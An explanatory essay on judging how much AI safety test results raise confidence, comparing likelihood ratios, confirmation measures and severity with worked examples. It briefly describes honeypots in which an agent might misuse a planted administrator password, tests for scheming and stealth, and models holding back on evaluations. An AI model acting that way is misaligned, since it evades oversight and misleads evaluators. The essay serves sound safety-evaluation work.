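# How to rank AI safety tests by how much they raise confidence in a system

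## What does it mean for a test to raise confidence in a system?

An AI safety test is a procedure for finding out whether an AI system causes, or could cause, harm. Developers test their systems before release, and outside reviewers, including government institutes and independent auditors, run their own tests. The results inform decisions about release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks published by leading developers commonly require developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and to analyze the remaining risk afterwards. A pass can give a reviewer real reason to trust a system, but some tests provide such weak evidence that passing them should barely change the reviewer's confidence.

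### Kinds of safety test

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. AdvBench, for example, consists of 520 prompts that ask a model for harmful material. Testers send the model every prompt and count the harmful replies. Because the prompts stay the same, testers can compare a model with other models or with its predecessor. Keeping the prompts fixed also has drawbacks. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers may optimise a system for the benchmark at the expense of other aims, and that a model's training data may have included the questions.

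In a red-team campaign, people or automated tools play the attacker and try to get past a system's safeguards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, cites a large competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes such exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measuring what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Researchers make that comparison with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

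A dangerous-capability test measures what a system can do when someone pushes it. One such test measured how well language models could help with laboratory protocols in virology. A low score would have been reassuring, but researchers found that the leading models did better than PhD-level experts.

An alignment test examines what a system tends to do when it has the choice. One design is the honeypot, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes as a situation in which the system could cause harm and apparently go undetected. A tester might leave an administrator's password in a folder that an AI agent has to read for an unrelated job, then watch whether the agent uses it.

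No single test settles whether to release a system, so some developers have begun to assemble their results into a safety case, a kind of document long used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's example, the objective is that the system should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability "red lines". The evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use online, with monitoring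 in place, and the safety case no longer applies once the model's abilities have grown past a stated margin. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

### A test, its result and the claim

People who write a safety case use test results as evidence, and they must explain why those results bear on the objective. That step is easy to skip because people conflate the test, the result and the safety claim in everyday talk. The test is the procedure, and the result is what happened when somebody ran it on a particular system. The safety claim is a stated proposition about the system that the result supports or undermines, such as "this model causes the harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses". A result is strong or weak evidence only in relation to a particular claim, and it can be strong for one claim and weak for another.

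Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends safety tests on this ground against the charge that they are nearly worthless. She argues that tests are informative about specific propositions, and that testers should state which ones. She adds that a harm rate depends on the testers' choices as well as the model, including how they tried to draw out the harm, how they scored the replies, which threat they had in mind and how they sampled. A stricter scoring rule raises the rate even though the model has not changed.

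A claim about safety can depend on much more than the test result used to support it. On the copyright prompts in HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, the older OpenAI model GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses this figure to calculate a company's expected legal liability for a year. The calculation multiplies the failure rate by four other quantities: how common such requests are among real users, how often a failure leads to legal enforcement, how many queries the platform handles, and how much each case costs. The benchmark provides fairly direct evidence about the model's replies to these prompts, but it doesn't measure the other four quantities, and a claim that liability will be small depends on all of them.

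Sometimes a test result supports a narrow claim that is true, while the broader claim is false. In an early test of whether models could exploit software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Barnett and Thiergart report that when another team gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result was decent evidence that the model exploited few of these flaws in that set-up, but poor evidence that it could not exploit them.

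Outside reviewers found the same problem in a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case was meant to show that the model lacked the ability to scheme, which means causing severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence came from tests of stealth, the ability to act without alerting the people in charge. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real deployment.

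The reviewers ask whether each result would be more expected if a claim were true than if it were false. Poor scores support the narrow claim that the model is bad at the tested tasks, because a run of them would be surprising from a model that was good at those tasks. They give much less support to the broad claim that the model could not be stealthy in deployment. A model that could be stealthy might still score poorly because the tasks differ from real work, the testers failed to bring out the ability, or the model held back.

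### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Probability theory gives the reviewers' question an exact form. The prior is the probability that somebody gives to the safety claim before the result is known, and the posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. It is convenient to turn both into odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, which Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, state in this form among others, connects the three:

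posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a reviewer starts at 0.8 and the system passes a test that safe systems pass four times as often as unsafe ones, the odds go from 4 to 16 and the posterior is 16/17, or about 0.94. A likelihood ratio above 1 supports safety, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the reviewer where she was. (Some writers put the ratio the other way up. Kaur does, so a value of 0.1 in her paper corresponds to 10 here.)

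People also often express the likelihood ratio in bits of evidence by taking its base-2 logarithm. One bit doubles the odds on the claim, two bits quadruple them, and a ratio of 10 is about 3.3 bits. Bits are useful because they can be added when two results are independent of each other given whether the claim is true. In that case the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

People will often disagree about the prior. Suppose the developer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the system is safe, a sceptical outside reviewer starts at 0.2, and both give the pass a likelihood ratio of 4. The pass multiplies the odds by four for each of them, so the developer ends at 0.94 and the reviewer at 0.5. The main practical advantage of the likelihood ratio is that two parties can discuss the worth of a test without first agreeing on how safe the system is. They do have to agree on how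 often safe and unsafe systems would pass, which may be no easier.

### High confidence and a rise in confidence

When people say a result "gives us confidence" in a system, they can mean that confidence is now high or that it has increased. Hájek and Joyce call the first absolute confirmation and the second incremental confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "firmness" and "relevance", and illustrates the difference with a test for a rare disease. A positive result makes the disease more probable, but the patient may still be very unlikely to have it.

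Passing a safety test can support the claim that a system is safe even when the system is still probably unsafe. If a reviewer thinks a system is only 5% likely to be safe, and it passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 4, her estimate rises to about 17%. If she had started at 99%, the same pass would raise her estimate to about 99.7%, a gain of less than one percentage point that is unlikely to change what she does. But the chance that the system is unsafe would also fall to about a quarter of what it was, so whether the effect counts as small depends on which of several measures of support one uses.

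Confidence can be high even after a result that counts against the claim. If a reviewer starts out 99.9% confident that a system is safe, and the result is ten times as probable for an unsafe system as for a safe one, she ends at about 99%. The statistician I. J. Good held that one should not say such evidence confirmed the hypothesis, however close to certainty the posterior remains. So a developer who announces 99% confidence after a round of testing has not shown what the testing contributed, because the figure might have been 99% or higher before the testing began.

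We can make three kinds of judgement about a rise in confidence, which correspond to the stages the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed for the study of confirmation. The qualitative judgement is whether the result supports the claim at all. It needs only the direction of the change, but it still limits how developers can interpret results, because if a pass supports the claim, a fail must count against it. A developer who takes good behaviour in a honeypot as a sign of alignment cannot then dismiss bad behaviour as the product of an unrealistic set-up. The comparative judgement is which of two results supports the claim more, which is what ranking tests requires. The quantitative judgement is how much more, which requires probabilities and a formula to combine them. Reviewers can often compare two results without putting a number on either, as Barrett and colleagues did with their grades of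 "moderate" and "weak".

### The broad test and the strict test

Inventing two tests and fixing their pass rates in advance lets us make all three judgements. Both test the claim that a given system is safe in some agreed sense. The broad test could be a short benchmark of plainly harmful requests. Safe systems pass it 95% of the time, and unsafe systems pass it 40% of the time. The strict test could be a long series of attacks by experts, in which a single borderline reply counts as a fail. Safe systems pass it only 30% of the time, and unsafe systems 3%.

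A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40 = 2.375 on the broad test and 0.30/0.03 = 10 on the strict one. A prior of 0.5 means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, and the posterior probabilities are 2.375/3.375 = 0.70 and 10/11 = 0.91.

| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 30% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 40% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2.375 | 10 |
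| Bits of evidence from a pass | 1.25 | 3.32 |
| Posterior after a pass (prior 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Posterior after a fail (prior 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Counting systems gives the same answer without the formula. If 500 of 1,000 systems are safe and 500 are unsafe, the broad test passes 475 safe systems and 200 unsafe ones, so 475 of the 675 systems that pass are safe, or 70%. The strict test passes 150 safe systems and 15 unsafe ones, so 150 of the 165 that pass are safe, or 91%. A system that passes the strict test still has a one in eleven chance of being unsafe, which would be far too high for a grave harm.

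A pass on the strict test raises confidence more than a pass on the broad test, but a developer deciding which test to run doesn't yet know the result, so the strict test is not necessarily the better one to run. Only 165 of the 1,000 systems would pass it, and a fail would lower the probability of safety only from 0.5 to 0.42, because most safe systems fail it too. A fail on the broad test would lower the probability to 0.08.

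## How is the strength of a test result measured, and when do the measures disagree?

A pass on the strict test leaves a reviewer's confidence at 0.91, and a pass on the broad test leaves it at 0.70. Which pass is stronger evidence depends on how she scores strength. Philosophers have proposed many support measures, which are formulas for how strongly a result supports a claim, and some of them rank the broad test higher. Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, sets out nine prominent ones. All nine give a positive score when a result raises the probability of the claim, a negative score when it lowers it, and zero when it makes no difference. A pass that supports safety on one measure therefore supports it on all nine, but the size of the score varies between measures, and this can change how the tests rank.

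### The nine measures

Six quantities define all of these measures. Let p be the prior, q the posterior after a pass, and f the posterior after a fail. Let s be the share of safe systems that pass, u the share of unsafe systems that pass, and e the share of all systems that pass, so e = ps + (1 − p)u. When p is 0.5, e is 0.675 for the broad test and 0.165 for the strict one.

The simplest measure is the difference, q − p, which is the number of percentage points the pass added to the probability of safety. The log-ratio, log₂(q/p), compares the same two probabilities by division, so a score of 1 means that the probability doubled. A claim that starts at 0.5 cannot have a log-ratio above 1, because its probability can at most double.

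The log-likelihood ratio, log₂(s/u), measures evidence in bits. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety arguments about engineered systems more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking in the Second World War. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed another measure, (s − u)/(s + u), in 1952. Dividing top and bottom by u gives (L − 1)/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio, s/u, so this measure always ranks results in the same order as the log-likelihood ratio. Its advantage is that it runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the result proves the claim.

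*On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) introduced a measure called Z, which compares confidence in a claim before a result (p) with confidence after it (q). When the result supports the claim, Z is (q − p)/(1 − p), the share of the remaining doubt that the result removes. When the result counts against the claim, Z is (q − p)/p, a negative number whose size is the share of the existing confidence that the result removes. The paper derives Z from seven other measures, which all give this same formula when each is divided by the most extreme value it could reach if the result settled the matter.

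The other four measures depend on more than the change from prior to posterior. The Christensen–Joyce difference, q − f, is the reviewer's confidence after a pass minus her confidence after a fail. Robert Nozick's likelihood difference, s − u, is the pass rate of safe systems minus that of unsafe systems. Medical testers know it as Youden's index and usually write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Mortimer's measure, s − e, is the pass rate of safe systems minus that of all systems. Rudolf Carnap's covariance, ps − pe, is the share of systems that are safe and pass, minus the share we would expect if passing had nothing to do with safety. Out of 1,000 systems, 475 are safe and pass the broad test, compared with an expected 337.5, so the covariance is 137.5 in 1,000, or 0.1375.

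Here are all nine for a pass on each test, with a prior of 0.5:

| Measure | Formula | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | q − p | 0.20 | **0.41** |
| Log-ratio | log₂(q/p) | 0.49 | **0.86** |
| Log-likelihood ratio | log₂(s/u) | 1.25 | **3.32** |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | (s − u)/(s + u) | 0.41 | **0.82** |
| Z | (q − p)/(1 − p) | 0.41 | **0.82** |
| Christensen–Joyce | q − f | **0.63** | 0.49 |
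| Nozick | s − u | **0.55** | 0.27 |
| Mortimer | s − e | **0.28** | 0.14 |
| Carnap's covariance | ps − pe | **0.14** | 0.07 |

The rows use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. Kemeny–Oppenheim and Z match here because the prior is 0.5. If the prior were 0.8, a pass on the broad test would score 0.52 on Z but still 0.41 on Kemeny–Oppenheim.

### Why the strict test leads on five measures and the broad test on four

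The split between the top five rows and the bottom four is no accident of the numbers. Suppose a reviewer has one claim and one prior and wants to rank passes on several tests. Then p is the same for every test, and the difference and the log-ratio plainly rise with q. So does Z, because its denominator contains only p. For the log-likelihood ratio, Bayes' theorem gives

s/u = [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

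and with p constant the right-hand side also rises with q. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure rises with s/u. Whichever pass leaves the higher posterior must therefore come out ahead on all five, for any pair of tests.

The other four also depend on how often systems pass. The prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs: p = eq + (1 − e)f. Rearranging this gives q − f = (q − p)/(1 − e), so the Christensen–Joyce measure is the plain difference divided by the fail rate. Carnap's covariance is e(q − p), the plain difference multiplied by the pass rate. Mortimer's measure is the covariance divided by p, and Nozick's is the covariance divided by p(1 − p). For a given rise in probability, all four measures are higher when passes are more common.

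A pass on the strict test raises the probability of safety by 41 points, twice as much as a pass on the broad test. But only 16.5% of systems pass the strict test, while 67.5% pass the broad one. The broad test ranks higher because its passes are about four times as common, which more than offsets the smaller rise from each.

With the claim and the prior held constant, the measures of Carnap, Mortimer and Nozick are multiples of one another, so they always rank tests in the same order. The Christensen–Joyce difference can give a different order. A test that every safe system and half of the unsafe ones pass scores 0.67 on Christensen–Joyce, above the broad test's 0.63, but 0.50 on Nozick's measure, below the broad test's 0.55. The Christensen–Joyce ranking can also change with the prior. For a sceptical reviewer whose prior is 0.2, the strict test scores 0.56 and the broad test 0.35, and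 the broad test scores higher only when the prior is above about 0.39. Nozick's measure doesn't depend on the prior, so the broad test scores higher on it whatever the reviewer's prior.

Once a reviewer has a result, it seems wrong to let the frequency of passes affect its score. If a system has just passed the strict test, the reviewer's confidence in it should be 0.91, even though few other systems would have passed. Including the frequency also has the odd effect that all four measures score a pass and a fail on the same test as equal in size and opposite in sign. On the broad test, Nozick's measure gives 0.55 for a pass and −0.55 for a fail, although the pass is worth 1.25 bits in favour of safety and the fail about 3.6 bits against.

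Crupi and colleagues report an argument by Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson against any measure with this symmetry. In the example, the claim is that a card drawn from a standard deck is a face card. Learning that the card is a jack proves the claim. Learning that it is not a jack counts only slightly against the claim, because the card could still be a queen or a king. A measure that gives the two pieces of evidence equal weight is therefore clearly wrong.

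The argument is persuasive for scoring a result, but less persuasive for choosing which test to run, because that choice depends on both possible outcomes and how likely each one is. Measures such as Nozick's are closer to what that choice requires.

### Different claims and different starting points

Even the five measures that rise with the posterior can disagree when the prior varies. The prior varies when someone compares results about different claims, such as those of a chemical-weapons test and a test of stealth, or when two people with different priors discuss the same passing result. For example, one result might raise the probability of a claim from 0.50 to 0.75, while another raises the probability of a different claim from 0.90 to 0.99.

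| | From 0.50 to 0.75 | From 0.90 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | **0.25** | 0.09 |
| Ratio of posterior to prior | **1.5** | 1.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | **11** |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.50 | **0.83** |
| Z | 0.50 | **0.90** |

Both orders make sense. Among 100 systems, the expected number of unsafe ones falls from 50 to 25 in the first situation and from 10 to 1 in the second. The first result lowers that number by more, 25 against 9, so the difference ranks it higher. The second lowers it by a larger share, nine-tenths against half, and may get a system over a demanding threshold for release.

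Two reviewers can disagree in the same way over one result, such as the earlier pass with a likelihood ratio of 4, when one starts at 5% and the other at 99%. The pass scores much higher for the sceptic on the difference (0.12 against 0.007), but much higher for the confident reviewer on Z (0.75 against 0.13). On the likelihood ratio, it scores 2 bits for both.

Examples from outside AI also favour different measures. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination* discusses one from George Schlesinger that compares two cases. In the first, engineers think that a type of aircraft has a 1 in a billion chance of crashing on a flight, then find a flaw that raises the chance to 1 in 100. In the second, a commander tells glider troops that bad weather has raised their chance of dying from 26% to 27%. Both probabilities rose by about one percentage point, yet the flaw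 seems to be much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death, which favours measuring strength by the ratio of the probabilities rather than the difference between them.

Roche then changes the glider case so that the weather raises a soldier's chance of dying from 1% to 99%. The aircraft's chance of crashing still rose by a factor of ten million, and the soldier's chance of dying by a factor of only 99, but the weather now seems to support its claim more. The likelihood ratio is also higher for the aircraft, at about 10 million compared with 9,801. So this case favours the difference over both ratios. Our intuitions about strength of evidence don't follow any one of these formulas across the whole range of priors.

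When the claims and priors vary enough, each measure can give a different ranking. Crupi and colleagues constructed four pairs of claim and evidence that eight measures ranked in eight different orders.

### The search for one correct measure

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999), Fitelson examined seven well-known arguments about evidence and found that the validity of each depended on the measure used. Philosophers had long known that there were several measures, but many had argued as though the choice made little difference. Fitelson found good reasons to prefer the difference measure to the log-ratio, but no compelling reason in the literature to prefer it to the log-likelihood ratio.

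Brössel showed in 2013 that no single measure can make all four of a set of standard arguments valid. Until then, it had still seemed possible that the difference measure would make every standard argument valid.

One disagreement concerns irrelevant additions to a claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model refuses requests for dangerous chemistry, with a prior of 0.5, and the model passes the broad test. The developer then adds an unrelated property, such as keeping users' data private, which has a probability of 0.8 whatever the result. The pass raises the probability of the original claim from 0.5 to about 0.70, and that of the combined claim from 0.40 to 0.56. Many philosophers accept that the pass supports the combined claim a little, so long as it supports the original claim more. The difference measure (0.20 against 0.16) and the likelihood ratio (2.375 against 1.93) both give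 the original claim more support, but the log-ratio and Mortimer's measure give the two claims the same score. A developer who reported either of those could add untested promises to a tested claim without lowering its score.

The ravens paradox leads to a different requirement. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe appears to support it. The usual reply is that a white shoe does support it, but much less than a black raven. Paul Horwich's version of this reply needs a measure that always assigns more support to the result that leaves the higher posterior. The five measures that rise with the posterior meet this requirement, and the other four fail it, as they did with the broad and strict tests.

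The remaining two arguments conflict. Fitelson wants a theory of evidence to extend deductive logic, so a result that proves a claim should receive the highest possible score, whatever the claim is. The log-likelihood ratio, Kemeny–Oppenheim and Z have this property. Franz Huber wants a measure to lead people towards claims that are both true and informative. He holds that if two claims end up almost equally probable, the bolder one should score higher, as it does on the difference and the log-ratio. A result that proves a model causes a harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses also proves the weaker claim that the model causes it in fewer than 1 in 100. Fitelson's requirement is that both claims receive the maximum score, but Huber's is that the bolder claim scores higher, so no formula can satisfy both.

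Attempts to derive the one correct measure from general principles haven't settled the question either. Peter Milne proved in 1996 that only the log-ratio satisfies a set of five constraints, and called it "the one true measure of confirmation". Huber (2008), in *Milne’s Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, altered the argument slightly and got the log-likelihood ratio. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, also arrives at the log-likelihood ratio, by requiring that the scores form at least an interval scale, on which equal gaps mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. This helps anyone who wants to say how much stronger one result is than another, but a reviewer who only wants to rank results doesn't need it.

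José Zalabardo argued more directly for the likelihood ratio in 2009, and Roche sets out that argument in order to answer it. Zalabardo compares two symptoms of asthma, wheezing and a dry cough. Most people with asthma have both. Few people without asthma wheeze, but quite a few have a dry cough. Wheezing is better evidence of asthma because it produces fewer false positives. Zalabardo thinks the same should hold when the claims differ. If weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but produces more false positives, then wheezing supports asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer. The likelihood ratio ranks them this way whatever the priors, but the ratio of posterior to prior may not.

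Roche replies with two cases in which the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true. In the first, the false-positive rate is 5 in a million and the claim's probability rises from 0.99 to almost 1. In the second, the rate is 10 in a million and the probability rises from about 0.05 to almost 1. The likelihood ratios are 200,000 and 100,000, so on Zalabardo's view the evidence in the first case gives more support. But that evidence added only about one percentage point to a nearly certain claim, while the evidence in the second case made an improbable claim nearly certain, so it is at least reasonable to say that the second gave more support.

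He concludes that there are two things to measure. One is how much a result increased the probability of a claim. The other is how well the result discriminates between the claim and its denial, and the likelihood ratio is a natural measure of that. A later paper by Roche, *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, distinguishes four ways to make "increase in probability" precise. We can measure the increase from the prior or from the posterior after the opposite result, and we can express it in plain points or as a share of the distance left to certainty. The plain difference, the Christensen–Joyce difference and Z each fit one of the four, but the likelihood ratio fits none.

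This reply refutes the claim that the likelihood ratio is the only proper measure, but the ratio is no less useful for tests. If a developer and an outside reviewer disagree about how safe a system was before the test, a measure of the increase in confidence will give them different scores for the same pass. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures how well a pass distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones.

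Roche's view is a form of pluralism, which James Joyce also defends. Pluralists hold that the measures capture different and equally legitimate ideas of evidence, so nobody has to choose one for all purposes. Brössel finds this attractive but points out that a pluralist has to show that each measure she keeps serves a purpose the others cannot, and has to give a principle for excluding the rest. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever measure makes the latest result look strongest and call it legitimate.

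There is also a little evidence on how people judge support without a formula. Crupi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 26 participants saw ten balls drawn without replacement from one of two urns. One urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and the other held 15 black and 25 white. The urn was chosen at random, and participants weren't told which it was. They judged how much each draw supported either urn. For the mostly black urn, the average correlation with their judgements was 0.76 for Z, 0.74 for the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, 0.73 for Nozick's, 0.57 for the plain difference and 0.49 for the posterior alone. So the participants were not simply reporting how probable each urn had become. But this was a small study of balls and urns with known contents, and it measured how people judge evidence, which may differ from how they should judge it.

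### The many ways of being unsafe

The likelihood ratio of a safety test depends on the mix of faults among unsafe systems. The urn example left this out because each urn had fixed contents, so the probability of drawing a black ball from it was also fixed. Unsafe systems differ from one another. One may give in to persistent attackers, while another may be harmless in English but not in other languages. The 40% of unsafe systems that pass the broad test is an average over all such faults, weighted by how common each one is.

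Suppose there are only two faults. Systems that give in to persistence pass the broad test 50% of the time and never pass the strict one. Systems that are harmful in languages other than English pass the broad test 10% of the time, because it includes prompts in many languages, and pass the strict test 12% of the time, because its expert attackers mostly work in English. If three-quarters of unsafe systems have the persistence fault, the average pass rates on the broad and strict tests are 40% and 3%, as before, but if only a quarter have it, they are 20% and 9%.

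| Unsafe systems with the persistence fault | Likelihood ratio, broad test | Likelihood ratio, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 2.375 | **10** |
| One quarter | **4.75** | 3.33 |

The ranking has reversed only because the judgement about which faults are common changed. The tests and the systems with each fault are the same as before. Two reviewers who agree on how often systems with each fault pass each test can therefore still disagree about which pass is stronger evidence, whether they use the likelihood ratio or any other measure that rises with the posterior.

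This weakens the main advantage of the likelihood ratio, which is that people can use it without agreeing on the prior probability that the system is unsafe. They still can't ignore their disagreement about how it would be unsafe if it were. The same problem can arise for safe systems, which also differ in how often they pass.

Making the claims narrower is a partial remedy. Against the persistence fault alone, a pass on the broad test has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and a pass on the strict test rules the fault out. Against the language fault, the ratio is 9.5 for the broad test and 2.5 for the strict test. These four results don't depend on how common the faults are, and they are more useful than a single average because they show where each test is weak. But the reviewer still needs to know the proportions of the faults to get one figure for safety as a whole. She also can't list faults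 that nobody has imagined. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls "something else" the catch-all hypothesis, and asks what probability any result could have under it.

### Severity

Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, argues that all support measures only score how well a result fits a claim, and that a good fit proves little if the testers would have got it even if the claim were false. She instead judges a test by its severity, the probability that it would have exposed the claim if the claim were false. The idea develops Karl Popper's demand that evidence should come from a sincere attempt to refute a hypothesis.

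For a pass-or-fail test, the severity of a pass is 1 − u, the probability that an unsafe system would have failed. With the original rates, the severity is 0.60 for the broad test and 0.97 for the strict one, so the strict test ranks higher, as it does on the likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio and severity can rank tests differently because severity, in this simple form, ignores how often safe systems pass. If safe systems pass a third test 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 18, above the strict test's 10, but the severity is 0.95, slightly below the strict test's 0.97. A more extreme test might pass 2% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones. Its severity is 0.99, the highest of these tests, yet a pass only doubles the odds that a system is safe. Mayo also requires that a result fit the claim. But a pass on this last test fits safety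 better than it fits the alternative, so the requirement helps only if somebody sets a minimum for the fit. Ranking tests by severity alone would give too much credit to tests that almost no system passes.

Severity works better than the likelihood ratio when a claim can be false in several ways. When the language fault is the common one, the broad test leads on the likelihood ratio, by 4.75 to 3.33, but the strict test leads on severity, by 0.91 to 0.80. We can also calculate severity against each fault separately and take the lowest figure, which doesn't require an estimate of how common the faults are. That figure is 0.50 for the broad test, against persistence, and 0.88 for the strict test, against the language fault. A reviewer who wants some assurance against every fault on her list has reason to prefer the strict test, even if the likelihood ratio favours the broad one. The lowest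 figure doesn't cover faults missing from the list, since nobody knows how likely a test is to expose them.

The approaches differ most clearly when an irrelevant claim is added to a supported one. Mayo's example takes Einstein's account of how gravity bends light, which astronomical data support, and adds a claim about radioactive water from Fukushima. Defenders of the likelihood ratio say the data support the combined claim less than they support Einstein's theory alone. Mayo replies that the data should not count as evidence for the combined claim at all, because nobody did anything that could have shown the claim about the water to be false.

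The developer who added data privacy to a claim about chemistry is in the same position. The likelihood ratio fell only from 2.375 to 1.93, which still looks like moderate support. But a model that refuses chemistry requests and leaks data would have passed 95% of the time, so the test would almost never have shown that the combined claim was false in this case. Severity gives the better warning here. A safety claim often combines several properties, and its likelihood ratio can look respectable even when the test examined only one of them.

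### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

Engineers have adopted some of these ideas but worry much less about which formula is correct. Assurance 2.0 is a framework for structured arguments about any critical system, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case later drew on it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, which they call the counterclaim, rather than merely fit the claim. They discuss Good's logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure as ways to weigh evidence.

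One reason to start from likelihoods is that they are often easier to estimate than posteriors. Given a test report, an engineer may find it hard to estimate the probability that the system is sound. The engineer can usually estimate more easily how probable such a report would be if the system were sound, and how probable if it were not.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is correct. In an AI benchmark, the oracle is the scoring rule. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how probable it would be if the oracle were unsound. The requirements have changed a little since the validation, which didn't test how the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby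 conclude that, without further information, the evidence is equally probable whether or not the oracle is sound, so the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence has no value.

Zero is probably too low. The oracle could also be unsound because it mishandles the requirements that stayed the same, and the old validation would probably have revealed that. The measure is zero only if the oracle can be unsound only in how it handles the new requirements. Otherwise it is above zero, by an amount that depends on how likely each kind of unsoundness is, as with the two faults.

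Perhaps for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on the measures or on the probabilities behind them. They recommend grades such as low, medium and high, and think most of the benefit comes from having to consider the counterclaim. A reviewer who does so may notice that the evidence is too weak for the claim, or look for evidence against it, and either helps protect her from seeing only what she hopes to see. Bloomfield and Rushby see some use for numbers in "what if" exercises, in which an analyst tries a range of probabilities to see how much the conclusion changes.

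This is sensible advice when nobody knows the pass rates, but reviewers who use grades still need to choose a measure. The two formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss always rank results in the same order. But a reviewer working informally may subtract one likelihood from the other without noticing that she has switched to Nozick's measure. She would then give the broad test's pass a higher grade than the strict test's, while a colleague who divided the likelihoods would grade the strict test's pass higher.

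## How much does a clean result prove when the harm is rare?

The broad and strict tests came with fixed pass rates. Testers of real systems seldom know these rates, but in one common situation they can calculate them. If a tester sends a model a set of independent prompts, the probability of a clean result, meaning no harmful replies, depends only on the number of prompts and the harm rate, which is the share of such prompts that draw a harmful reply. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is good evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one.

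### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Suppose that an unsafe model has a harm rate of a, and a safe one has a lower rate, b. The unsafe model answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − a, and n independent prompts with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. For the safe model the probability is (1 − b)ⁿ. Therefore

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − b)/(1 − a)]ⁿ

When both rates are small, the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio is close to n(a − b), the average number of extra harms the unsafe model would produce. If the harm gets rarer and the number of prompts stays the same, n(a − b) shrinks towards zero and the ratio falls towards 1.

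Kaur applies this formula to pairs in which the safe rate is half the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that she says safety reports most often claim. Her paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and she claims no novelty for the mathematics, which goes back to at least 1983. Converted to the convention used here, her results for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, are as follows:

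| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Bits | Posterior (prior 0.5) | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 46,049 |

If an unsafe model gives harmful replies to 1 in 100 prompts, it would give about five across 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, it would give 0.05 on average. It would then get a clean result about 95% of the time, nearly as often as a safe model, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from one.

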